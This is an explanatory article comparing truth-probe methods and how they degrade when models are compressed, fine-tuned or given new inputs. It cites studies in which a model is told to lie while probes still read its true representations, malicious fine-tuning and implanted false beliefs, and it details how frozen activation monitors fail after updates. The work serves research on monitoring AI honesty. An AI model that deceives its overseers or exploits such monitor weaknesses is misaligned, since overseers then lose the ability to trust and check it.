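# How truth probes degrade when a language model or its inputs change: supervised and unsupervised methods compared

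## What is a truth probe, and what can change underneath it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, some of which carry information about whether the sentence is true. A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the activations to classify the sentence as true or false, without using any text the model writes. Researchers have built truth probes since the early 2020s to study how models represent facts and in the hope of detecting when a model's statements differ from what it represents internally.

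A truth probe is fitted to one version of a model, but developers compress models, train them further and replace them, and users feed them text unlike anything in the probe's training data. These changes may degrade some of the main types of truth probe more than others. Logistic regression and the mass-mean method learn from statements labelled true or false, while contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels. Polarity-aware methods account separately for affirmative and negated statements.

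### From a sentence to a score

A language model given the statement "Paris is in France" splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each of the model's layers then computes a new vector for every token from the output of the layer below. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the vector of token *i* after layer *j* as **h**ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole statement, and most truth probes read that one.

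In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested which activations affect whether a model judges a statement to be true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the claim that Chicago is in Canada, then swapped in activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, one token and one layer at a time. Swaps pushed the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE at three groups of positions: over the city's name, over the last word of the statement and its full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They trained their probes on activations from the second group.

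Call the vector at the chosen layer and token **x**. A linear probe has a weight vector **w** of the same length and an offset *b*, and its score is

*s* = **w** · **x** + *b*.

The probe multiplies each activation in **x** by its weight in **w**, adds up the products and adds the offset *b* to get a score *s*. A high score means "true". Many probes also pass *s* through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), to get a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability. Training the probe adjusts **w** and *b* but doesn't change the model. The score depends only on the part of **x** that lies along **w**, so moving **x** at right angles to **w** doesn't change it (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). Researchers call a direction a truth direction if true statements on many subjects lie further along it than false ones.

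The direction a truth probe finds comes from the model's training, though not every model has it in a consistent form. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, four types of probe ranked true statements above false ones at or near chance (0.50 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing), compared with a perfect 1.0 with the real weights. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions in all six topics tested in the older Llama-2-7B, but succeeded in all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The direction may also represent what is commonly believed rather than what is true. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot separate the two using simple, uncontroversial statements like theirs.

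### Why overseers want the reading

Researchers are interested in probes because a model's output and its activations sometimes disagree. In an early example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), a model gives high probability to "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, although a probe of its hidden states can be more accurate than its answers. In *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), Fu, Long and colleagues produced the disagreement on purpose by telling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to act as a dishonest assistant. Its true-or-false answers became unreliable, but logistic-regression probes trained on its upper layers still came close to 100% accuracy, whether the prompt asked for honesty or for lies.

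A model role-playing Aristotle will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) scales truth-probe scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures raised the score of their outdated beliefs by only 0.05. Training that makes a model broadly malicious raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. It would have been hard to tell from the transcripts alone whether a model was playing a role or its representations had changed.

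Probes also need little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) notes that developers now run them in production to detect misuse. Much of the evidence on how probes degrade comes from these monitors, which detect harmful requests rather than falsehoods.

### Why some probes do without labels

Anyone can label "Paris is in France" as true, but labels are less reliable for statements that people get wrong or cannot judge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model trained to imitate people may learn their errors, and that one trained to please human raters may learn to write falsehoods the raters cannot detect. A probe fitted to people's labels may likewise learn what the labellers think rather than what is true. If models come to encode facts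 their overseers don't know, the labels will be least reliable on questions about those facts, where a probe would be most useful.

Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) as a way to train a probe without labels. Because "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question, CCS searches for a direction along which the two answers get confident and opposite scores. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%, so doing without good labels where they exist loses considerable accuracy. Putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS does not identify which end of the direction means "true", so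 its figures here use whichever reading scored higher on the test set.

The argument for label-free methods still holds, but their record is mixed. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets closer to what overseers would face in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In some datasets, another feature stood out more than truth. In others, nearly all the training examples fell in one class, or some questions had no definite answer. None of the methods they tried, including CCS, was reliable on any of these problems.

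### Four kinds of change

The smallest change is numerical noise. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Graphics processors change that order with the batch size, the number of inputs they process together. Khatri found that in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size changed the model's activations by about 1%.

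Quantization, the most common form of compression, stores each of a model's weights in 8, 4 or even 2 bits instead of 16, permanently rounding them. Developers design it to preserve the model's outputs, and it might preserve the activations too.

Fine-tuning continues training a model on new data, either by updating all the weights or by training a small add-on such as LoRA, and nothing in the procedure preserves the direction a probe relies on. Replacing a model with its next release is the same kind of change if the developer made the new version by further training the old one. If the developer trained the new version from scratch, there is little reason to expect its activations to line up with the old model's.

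An input change alters the text but leaves the model as it was. The statement may contain a "not", concern a new topic, or follow an instruction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on arithmetic mostly transferred better to simple factual statements when the prompt included an instruction.

Noise, compression and fine-tuning all change how the model turns text into activations, so the same sentence, such as "Paris is in France", yields a different **x**. When only the inputs change, that sentence still yields the same **x**, and any problems come from sentences unlike those in the probe's training set. A probe's success with negation therefore isn't evidence that it will work after fine-tuning. The two kinds of change can overlap when a model generates text, because a rounding difference can make it choose another word, and the probe then reads a different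 text. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size made a quarter of the outputs differ by the twentieth token.

### Frozen and refit probes

A probe can be tested on an updated model in two ways. A frozen probe is the old probe applied unchanged, while a refit probe is a new one trained on the updated model's activations. If the frozen probe fails and the refit probe succeeds, the activations still contain the information but represent it differently. If both fail, the model may have lost the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

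Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that updates mostly moved the information his probes relied on rather than erasing it. He trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data and likely refusals, then froze them and updated the models. Fine-tuning often made the frozen probes perform worse, but in the 42 cases where he trained new ones, they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a more mixed result. As a model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refit at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss. Neither study tested truth probes, but the distinction between moved and lost information applies to them too. Fu and colleagues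 trained their probes on the compressed model's own activations, so their result shows that the information survived compression, but not whether a probe trained on the uncompressed model would still have detected it.

Refitting a probe takes little compute, so *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) recommends it after any fine-tuning of the model. But someone has to know that the model changed, and a supervised probe needs labelled examples again.

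A frozen probe's accuracy can also drop because what the model represents as true has changed. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) trained false facts into a model, and standard truth probes then scored the implanted facts as true and the real ones as false. These scores were wrong about the world, but they may have accurately reflected what the model now represented as true.

### Ranking, thresholds and ten statements

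Studies also differ in what they mean when they say a probe "works". Suppose a probe gives ten statements the invented scores below, and scores at or above a threshold of 0.5 count as true. The last column shows the scores after an update that adds 1 to each.

| Statement | Label | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Seventy is larger than sixty. | true | 2.1 | 3.1 |
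| Humans need oxygen. | true | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Tokyo is in Japan. | true | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Hanoi is not in Poland. | true | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Paris is not in France. | false | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Chicago is in Canada. | false | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| The sun orbits the moon. | false | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sixty is larger than seventy. | false | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Hanoi is in Poland. | false | −2.2 | −1.2 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. Before the update it is 8 out of 10, because the probe gets both negated statements wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of false statements that the probe calls true, here 1 in 5. The true-positive rate is the share of true statements that it calls true, here 4 in 5. Together these two rates make up the operating point. AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher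 than a randomly chosen false one. The probe orders 24 of the 25 such pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.96.

After the update, the probe ranks the statements in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.96. Accuracy is also still 80%, but the false-positive rate has doubled to 40% because the probe now classifies "Chicago is in Canada" as true. Accuracy did not change because the probe also began to classify "Hanoi is not in Poland" as true, which is correct and offsets the new error. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would restore every earlier classification.

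This happens with real models. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes for harmful prompts to flag 1% of harmless ones, then ran the same probes on updated models. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst of 18 cases, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Khatri tested much smaller disturbances and found that changes in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. A nearly unchanged AUROC is therefore evidence that a probe's direction still works, but little evidence about how often the probe will flag prompts.

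### Which combinations researchers have tested

No study appears to have put all four kinds of probe through the same change to a model. The published work covers the ground unevenly:

| Change | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | CCS | Polarity-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical noise | frozen, on sentiment and spam | no test found | no test found | no test found |
| Compression | frozen, on harm and privacy; refit, on truth | no test found | no test found | no test found |
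| Fine-tuning or new release | frozen, mostly on harm and privacy; a little on truth | on truth, from base to post-trained models | no test found | no test found |
| Inputs | on truth | on truth | on truth | on truth, chiefly negation |

The bottom row covers direct comparisons of the methods. For example, Marks and Tegmark trained logistic regression, mass-mean and CCS probes on the same statements and tested them on other topics and sentence forms, without changing the model. Nearly all the results in the rows above come from logistic regression, and most of those results are from probes for something other than truth.

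Two studies of fine-tuning are partial exceptions. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed mass-mean truth directions in base models and their post-trained versions, and found the directions highly similar. Sturgeon and colleagues applied a base model's logistic-regression truth probe to fine-tuned models to check their retrained probes, but they were measuring shifts in what the models represent, not the probe's accuracy. CCS has the strongest claim to work where human labels are unavailable, but no one seems to have tested a CCS probe, without retraining it, after any change to the model.

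## How does each method find its truth direction?

Every probe in this comparison computes a score of the form **w** · **x** + *b*. The methods differ in how they choose **w** and *b* and in what data they need.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression needs a set of statements with labels, *y* = 1 for true and *y* = 0 for false. The logistic function turns each statement's score into a probability *p* that the statement is true. A true statement adds −log *p* to the loss, and a false one adds −log(1 − *p*). A true statement with *p* = 0.9 therefore adds 0.11, while one with *p* = 0.1 adds 2.30, so a confident mistake costs more than twenty times as much as a confident correct answer. Over *n* statements, training minimises

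*L* = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + (λ/2) ‖**w**‖².

No formula gives the best **w** directly, so an optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps. The loss is shaped like a bowl, and whenever λ is above zero, a single weight vector minimises it. The optimiser reaches this vector from any starting point.

The last term is the regularisation penalty, which keeps the weights small. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some flat boundary almost always separates a few hundred true and false statements perfectly. Once the probe has found one, doubling **w** and *b* lowers the loss further, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever. Marks and Tegmark point out that **w** then approaches the direction that gives the widest margin, which depends only on the few statements closest to the boundary. A larger λ gives the other statements more influence. When λ is very large,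 **w** points from the average false statement to the average true one, which is the mass-mean direction. Two studies that both report "logistic regression" may therefore have used noticeably different directions.

The penalty also makes the scale of the activations matter. To change the score by the same amount, an activation that varies by 0.01 needs a weight a thousand times larger than one that varies by 10, and the penalty on that weight is a million times larger. Many researchers therefore standardise the activations first, subtracting each one's mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. Those means and standard deviations become part of the probe, so a frozen probe keeps them even if the updated model's activations have a different average. Recomputing them takes no labels, but the probe is then no longer strictly frozen.

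### Mass-mean probes

A mass-mean probe also needs labelled statements, but not an optimiser. Its direction is

**w** = **μ**ₜ − **μ**ᶠ,

where **μ**ₜ is the average activation of the true statements and **μ**ᶠ that of the false ones. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) takes these averages over all correct and all incorrect statements, whether affirmative or negated. Marks and Tegmark subtract the overall mean from the activations beforehand and use no offset.

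They proposed the method because logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when one exists. Suppose truth lies along one direction and another feature, such as topic, lies along a direction that is not at right angles to it. Topic then affects the score of a probe that points along the truth direction, so logistic regression tilts **w** to reduce the interference. The tilted probe classifies better, but it no longer points along the truth direction.

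A made-up model with only two activations shows the size of the effect. The average true statement is at (2, 0) and the average false one at (−2, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (4, 0) and the probe ignores the second activation. Topic pushes both activations up or down together, with a variance of 4, and each also has independent noise with a variance of 1. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the mass-mean probe classifies 81% of statements correctly. The second activation doesn't depend on truth, but it shifts with topic just as the first does, so subtracting four-fifths of it from the first cancels most of topic's effect and raises accuracy to 93%. The new direction, (5, −4), is 39 degrees from the mass-mean direction.

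The corrected version of the mass-mean probe makes this adjustment in every dimension at once:

**w** = **C**⁻¹(**μ**ₜ − **μ**ᶠ).

Here **C** is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each class's mean. It shows how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. In the example, both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4. Statisticians call this probe linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction, given unlimited data, if the activations for true and false statements follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

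The correction helps only if new statements vary in the same way as the training statements, so Marks and Tegmark used it on held-out statements from the training dataset and used the plain difference of means on every other dataset. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. With 4,096 activations per statement, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and estimating it from 354 statements, the size of one of their datasets, gives a matrix with no inverse. Researchers then have to use an approximate inverse or add a small constant to the diagonal.

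To test which direction the model uses, Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and checked whether the model labeled them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labeled them true with as much confidence as it did true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mass-mean direction from statements about cities scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In LLaMA-2-70B the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the mass-mean direction's advantage may not hold in larger models.

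A simple direction can also leave information unused. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared an axis that required no training with a full linear probe on the same activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The axis reached an AUROC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989.

### TTPD

Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced this failure to a second direction, and designed TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction) to deal with it. They model the activation vector of a statement as

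**x** = **μ** + τ t_G + τ*q* t_P,

plus whatever the model leaves unexplained. **μ** is the average activation for the set the statement belongs to, such as negated statements about cities. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *q* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, along which truth has the same effect in both kinds of statement. The vector t_P is the polarity-sensitive direction, along which the effect of truth reverses under negation.

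Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1.5). A mass-mean probe trained only on the affirmative statements has the direction (2, 3), and gives these scores:

| Statement | Label | **x** − **μ** | Score along (2, 3) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (1, 1.5) | 6.5 | 1 |
| Hanoi is in Poland. | false | (−1, −1.5) | −6.5 | −1 |
| Hanoi is not in Poland. | true | (1, −1.5) | −2.5 | 1 |
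| Paris is not in France. | false | (−1, 1.5) | 2.5 | −1 |

The affirmative-only probe misclassifies both negated statements, while t_G classifies all four statements correctly. Under this model of the activations, an affirmative-only mass-mean probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true whenever t_P is longer than t_G. If t_P is shorter, the probe still classifies negated statements correctly, but their scores shrink. *Truth is Universal* reports the two-dimensional pattern in LLaMA and Gemma models.

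To estimate the two directions, TTPD subtracts each set's mean and finds the t_G and t_P that minimise the total squared distance between the activations and the formula's predictions. This is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses a simpler calculation that works when all the sets are the same size and half the statements in each are true. In that case, t_G points along t_A + t_N and t_P along t_A − t_N, where t_A is the mean activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and t_N is the same difference for negated statements. In the example, t_A is (2, 3) and t_N is (2, −3), so their sum is (4, 0) and their difference is (0, 6).

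With balanced data like this, a mass-mean probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements also finds t_G. An experiment that trains TTPD on both kinds of statements but mass-mean on affirmative statements alone therefore mostly compares training sets.

TTPD does add a further step when it classifies statements. It first fits a logistic regression that separates affirmative statements from negated ones, which gives a polarity direction **d**. This is a different vector from t_P: **d** indicates whether a statement contains a negation, while t_P captures how negation changes the effect of truth. TTPD then reduces each statement to two numbers, its positions along t_G and **d**, and fits a second logistic regression to those two numbers using the truth labels. The final score is

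*s* = α(t_G · **x**) + β(**d** · **x**) + γ,

where the second logistic regression chooses α, β and γ. The middle term lets the threshold along t_G differ between affirmative and negated statements. The classifier leaves out t_P, because a high value along it indicates truth in an affirmative statement and falsehood in a negated one. The result is still a linear probe, with **w** = αt_G + β**d** and *b* = γ. It is also fully supervised, since it needs a truth label and a polarity label for every training statement.

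Some later work keeps only the general direction, t_G. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted it once on Qwen3-32B, using four sets of 354 statements about cities and Spanish words, including negations, then applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned models. Its AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.94 and 1.00. This adds a test of polarity-aware probes under fine-tuning to the combinations tabulated earlier.

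A TTPD probe's weights don't reliably show what the model uses when it answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of candidate features. Only about 12% of the features most closely aligned with the probe were also among those that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. Removing features in both groups changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing the same number of features that were only in the probe-aligned group changed 6%.

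### Contrast-consistent search

CCS starts from contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs in which exactly one is true. Burns and colleagues made them by appending each possible answer to a question, as in "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". For film reviews, the two answers were "positive" and "negative". Marks and Tegmark instead paired statements with their negations, and "larger than" statements with "smaller than" ones.

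The two inputs in a pair differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word. A probe could give every "Yes" a probability of 0.98 and every "No" 0.02, which would be confident and perfectly consistent without saying anything about truth. CCS therefore normalises the two halves separately:

**x̃**₊ = (**x**₊ − **μ**₊) / **σ**₊ and **x̃**₋ = (**x**₋ − **μ**₋) / **σ**₋.

Here **μ**₊ and **σ**₊ are the mean and standard deviation of all the "Yes" activations, and **μ**₋ and **σ**₋ are the mean and standard deviation of all the "No" activations. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, scale by the standard deviation as shown. Burns and colleagues scale slightly differently and consider scaling less important than subtracting the means.

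Normalisation works best when each answer is right about half the time. If "Yes" were right for nearly every question, the true statements would nearly all end in "Yes" and the false ones in "No", so subtracting the means would remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, which requires labels. They also recomputed the means for each new dataset when they tested whether a probe transferred, so using CCS this way on new material requires a batch of unlabelled pairs from that material.

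The probe then assigns each half a probability, *p*₊ for "Yes" and *p*₋ for "No", and training minimises the average over all pairs of

*L* = (1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when one of them is 0. Suppose the probe gives "Is Paris in France? Yes" a score of 2.2 and the "No" version a score of −1.4. The logistic function turns these into probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.2, as shown in the first row below. The other rows show the loss for other probabilities.

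| *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A useless probe could minimise either term alone. A probe that gave every input 0.5 would have no consistency loss, and one that gave every input 0 would have no confidence loss. Together, the two terms favour probes that give one answer a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

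This loss has more than one low point, so the direction that training finds depends on where it starts. Burns and colleagues did ten runs, each starting from a random direction and making 1,000 passes through the data, and kept the run with the lowest loss. They needed no labels to choose between runs, because the loss doesn't use any. They usually trained on about 600 questions per dataset, although far fewer were often enough. Fry and colleagues compared 20 runs and found that separate runs can still end in different directions.

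To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates that "Yes" is right:

½[*p*₊ + (1 − *p*₋)] = ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

This is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes". Fry and colleagues show that the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when **w** · (**x̃**₊ − **x̃**₋) is positive, that is, when the "Yes" half has the higher score. The offset *b* cancels out, and so does any shift that affects both halves equally. Scores of 5 and 3 would also give "Yes", even though both are on the same side of zero. CCS can therefore answer questions correctly without separating true inputs from false ones. When Fry and colleagues plotted T5-base's activations on a set of reading-comprehension questions, the CCS boundary did not cleanly separate true inputs from false ones.

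This advantage depends on having both halves of the pair when the probe is used. Marks and Tegmark also tested CCS probes on datasets without matched negations, such as statements about companies. A probe has to score each of those statements without a paired negation, so a shift in the activations doesn't cancel out.

The first two rows of the table have the same loss, so CCS cannot determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues suggest a way to find out without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" in one group and "Hanoi is in Poland" in the other. One of them must be false, so "Paris is in France and Hanoi is in Poland" is also false, and whichever group the probe puts that sentence in is the false one. Joining the two with "or" instead gives a sentence that must be true. This works only if the model represents the truth of compound sentences along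 the same direction as the truth of simple ones.

Burns and colleagues instead used labels in their tests to decide which of the probe's two readings was correct. This can be done with only a few labels. CCS was right 71% of the time on average under the correct reading. At that accuracy, one labelled question will identify the correct reading 71% of the time, and a majority vote over eleven independent questions will identify it about 93% of the time.

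### CRC-TPC, a simpler relative of CCS

Burns and colleagues also tried replacing the CCS loss with principal component analysis. Contrastive Representation Clustering with the top principal component (CRC-TPC) builds and normalises the same pairs, then subtracts one half from the other to get **x̃**₊ − **x̃**₋ for each question. If truth is the main remaining difference between the halves, these vectors form two clusters on opposite sides of zero, one for questions whose answer is "Yes" and one for "No". The vectors then vary most along the line through the two clusters, so the direction of that line is their top principal component. CRC-TPC uses this direction as **w** and classifies each question by which side of zero its vector falls on.

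The calculation has no random starting point, so it gives the same direction every time, but labels or compound sentences are still needed to determine which end means "true". The direction with the most variance also may not be the truth direction. Burns and colleagues note that a model could scale up its activations along one direction and compensate in later layers, which would change the top component without changing the model's behaviour.

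CRC-TPC averaged 70.1% accuracy in their tests, about one point below CCS. Fry and colleagues found the opposite order on a smaller set of models and datasets, with 73.1% for the principal component and 71.1% for CCS. The two methods found very different directions despite their similar accuracy. The cosine similarity between their directions (1 if identical, 0 if at right angles) averaged 0.17, compared with an average of 0.78 between two CCS runs.

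### Polarity-Aware CCS

Polarity-Aware CCS (PA-CCS) is a way of evaluating CCS probes, although its name suggests an unsupervised counterpart to TTPD. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) pairs harmful statements with safe ones. Some pairs are direct negations, and others only express contrasting views, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Adding "Yes" and "No" to each statement in a pair gives four inputs. The paper trains a CCS probe on these inputs with the ordinary CCS loss, then uses the four resulting probabilities to calculate two measures of how consistently the probe treats opposed statements.

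The PA-CCS paper at one point describes the method as adding a consistency constraint to CCS, but the training loss contains no such constraint, and the paper states that improving the probe's performance is not a goal. A good PA-CCS result is therefore evidence that an ordinary CCS probe handled a set of statements consistently. TTPD finds the truth direction in a different, supervised way, and a good TTPD result is evidence for that method.

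### What the scores mean

All these methods can produce a number between 0 and 1, but that number is not necessarily a well-calibrated probability. A mass-mean probe's numbers depend on the length of **w**, which is set by the distance between two averages, not by how often the probe is right. Fry and colleagues tested CCS probes on different parts of the UnifiedQA model, using the reading-comprehension questions. One probe gave confident probabilities and was right 52.3% of the time, while another gave much less confident ones and was right 97.8% of the time.

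A two-class probe must also label a statement true or false even when the model knows nothing about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on such statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They note that a score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot read what the model represents. They propose a probe with a third class for statements that are neither true nor false.

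### The methods compared

PA-CCS has no row of its own in this table because its probe is a CCS probe.

| Method | Truth labels needed | Contrast pairs needed | How it finds **w** | Effect of the random seed | What decides which end means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | no | iterative | none, for the same training data and λ > 0 | labels |
| Mass-mean | yes | no | closed form | none | labels |
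| Mass-mean with covariance correction | yes | no | closed form, if the covariance matrix has an inverse | none | labels |
| TTPD | yes, and polarity labels | no, but it needs both affirmative and negated statements | closed form for t_G, iterative for **d** and the final classifier | none, for the same training data and λ > 0 | labels |
| CCS | no | yes | iterative, keeping the best of several runs | runs can find different directions | compound sentences in principle, labels in practice |
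| CRC-TPC | no | yes | closed form | none | compound sentences in principle, labels in practice |

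## Why might the same change hurt one method more than another?

How much a change in the activations alters a probe's scores depends on the probe's weight vector **w**. Each method chooses **w** differently, so we can use the methods' formulas to make some predictions about which probes will degrade most. The worked examples with two activations or two directions use invented numbers to illustrate what the formulas imply, and are not findings about real models.

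### Noise and the supervised probes

Suppose a model has two activations. Within the true statements, and within the false ones, each activation has a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 0.9. The average true statement is one unit higher than the average false one on the first activation and no different on the second:

**C** = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and **μ**ₜ − **μ**ᶠ = (1, 0).

The mass-mean direction is (1, 0). The covariance-corrected direction is (1, −0.9), which logistic regression approaches here if the activations follow normal distributions and there is plenty of data. To compare the two, divide the distance between the average scores of the two classes by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

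separation = **w** · (**μ**ₜ − **μ**ᶠ) / √(**w**ᵀ**Cw**).

With either direction, the two classes' average scores differ by 1. Mass-mean scores have a variance of 1, so their separation is 1. The corrected direction subtracts the second activation, which cancels most of the variation the two activations share. This reduces the variance to 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19 and increases the separation to 2.29. With a threshold halfway between the class averages, the mass-mean probe classifies 69% of statements correctly and the corrected probe 87%.

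Suppose an update adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each activation, while both probes stay frozen. The noise raises the variance of each probe's scores by ‖**w**‖², which is 1 for the mass-mean probe and 1.81 for the corrected probe. Both variances become 2, so both separations fall to 0.71. If the noise has a variance of 4, the separation is 0.45 for the mass-mean probe and 0.37 for the corrected probe.

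The corrected probe loses more because it relies on a direction in which the activations vary little. The two activations mostly rise and fall together, so their variance is 1.9 along the diagonal (1, 1) but only 0.1 along the diagonal (1, −1). Marks and Tegmark show that the correction is equivalent to whitening, which rescales the activations to vary equally in every direction, and then taking the difference of means. Whitening stretches the (1, −1) direction more than four times as much as the (1, 1) direction, and 95% of the corrected probe's squared separation comes from (1, −1). Noise with a variance of 1 multiplies the variance along (1, −1) by 11 but raises the variance along (1, 1) by only about half.

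This holds beyond the example. The correction shifts weight towards directions that vary less within a class, so for a **w** of the same length, the corrected probe's scores vary no more within a class than the mass-mean probe's. Adding independent noise of equal variance to every activation therefore reduces the corrected probe's separation by at least as large a share as the mass-mean probe's. The corrected probe may still be the better one. With a noise variance of 0.1, it leads by 1.64 to 0.95, and it stays ahead until the noise variance equals the activations' original variance. In a real model with thousands of activations, some directions may have a variance far below 0.1, and much smaller noise could erase the lead of a probe that relies on them.

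Refitting a probe on the noisy activations changes the comparison because the best direction depends on the noise. If the noise has variance *v*, the best direction becomes (1, −0.9/(1 + *v*)), which approaches the mass-mean direction as *v* grows. The table gives the separations for the frozen probes and the refit probe.

| Noise added to each activation | Corrected, frozen | Mass-mean, frozen | Best direction after the change | Refit |
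|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.29 | 1.00 | (1, −0.90) | 2.29 |
| variance 1, independent | 0.71 | 0.71 | (1, −0.45) | 0.79 |
| variance 4, independent | 0.37 | 0.45 | (1, −0.18) | 0.45 |
| variance 4, correlation 0.9 | 1.03 | 0.45 | (1, −0.90) | 1.03 |
| variance 4, correlation −0.9 | 0.27 | 0.45 | (1, 0.54) | 0.53 |

The last two rows show that correlated noise can reverse the result. If the noise pushes both activations in the same direction, as the original variation does, the corrected probe cancels most of it and keeps more than twice the separation of the mass-mean probe. If the noise pushes them in opposite directions, the corrected probe adds the two errors and does even worse than with independent noise. Correlated noise is plausible in a real model because each layer computes many activations from the same inputs, so an error in one input affects all of them. We therefore can't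 predict from theory which supervised probe will degrade less unless we know how the errors in different activations are related.

A change of inputs can do similar damage without adding noise. If the two activations still have a variance of 1 on new statements but are no longer correlated, the corrected probe's separation falls from 2.29 to 0.74, while the mass-mean probe's stays at 1. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found a similar pattern with medical facts written in different styles. On clinical notes, written in telegraphic shorthand, the difference-of-means probe beat logistic regression in all four models tested, by an average of 0.070 in AUROC. The two were nearly equal on the other styles. The paper suggests that logistic regression had overfitted to the textbook prose used for training, but it did not test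 that explanation.

### How much the regularisation setting matters

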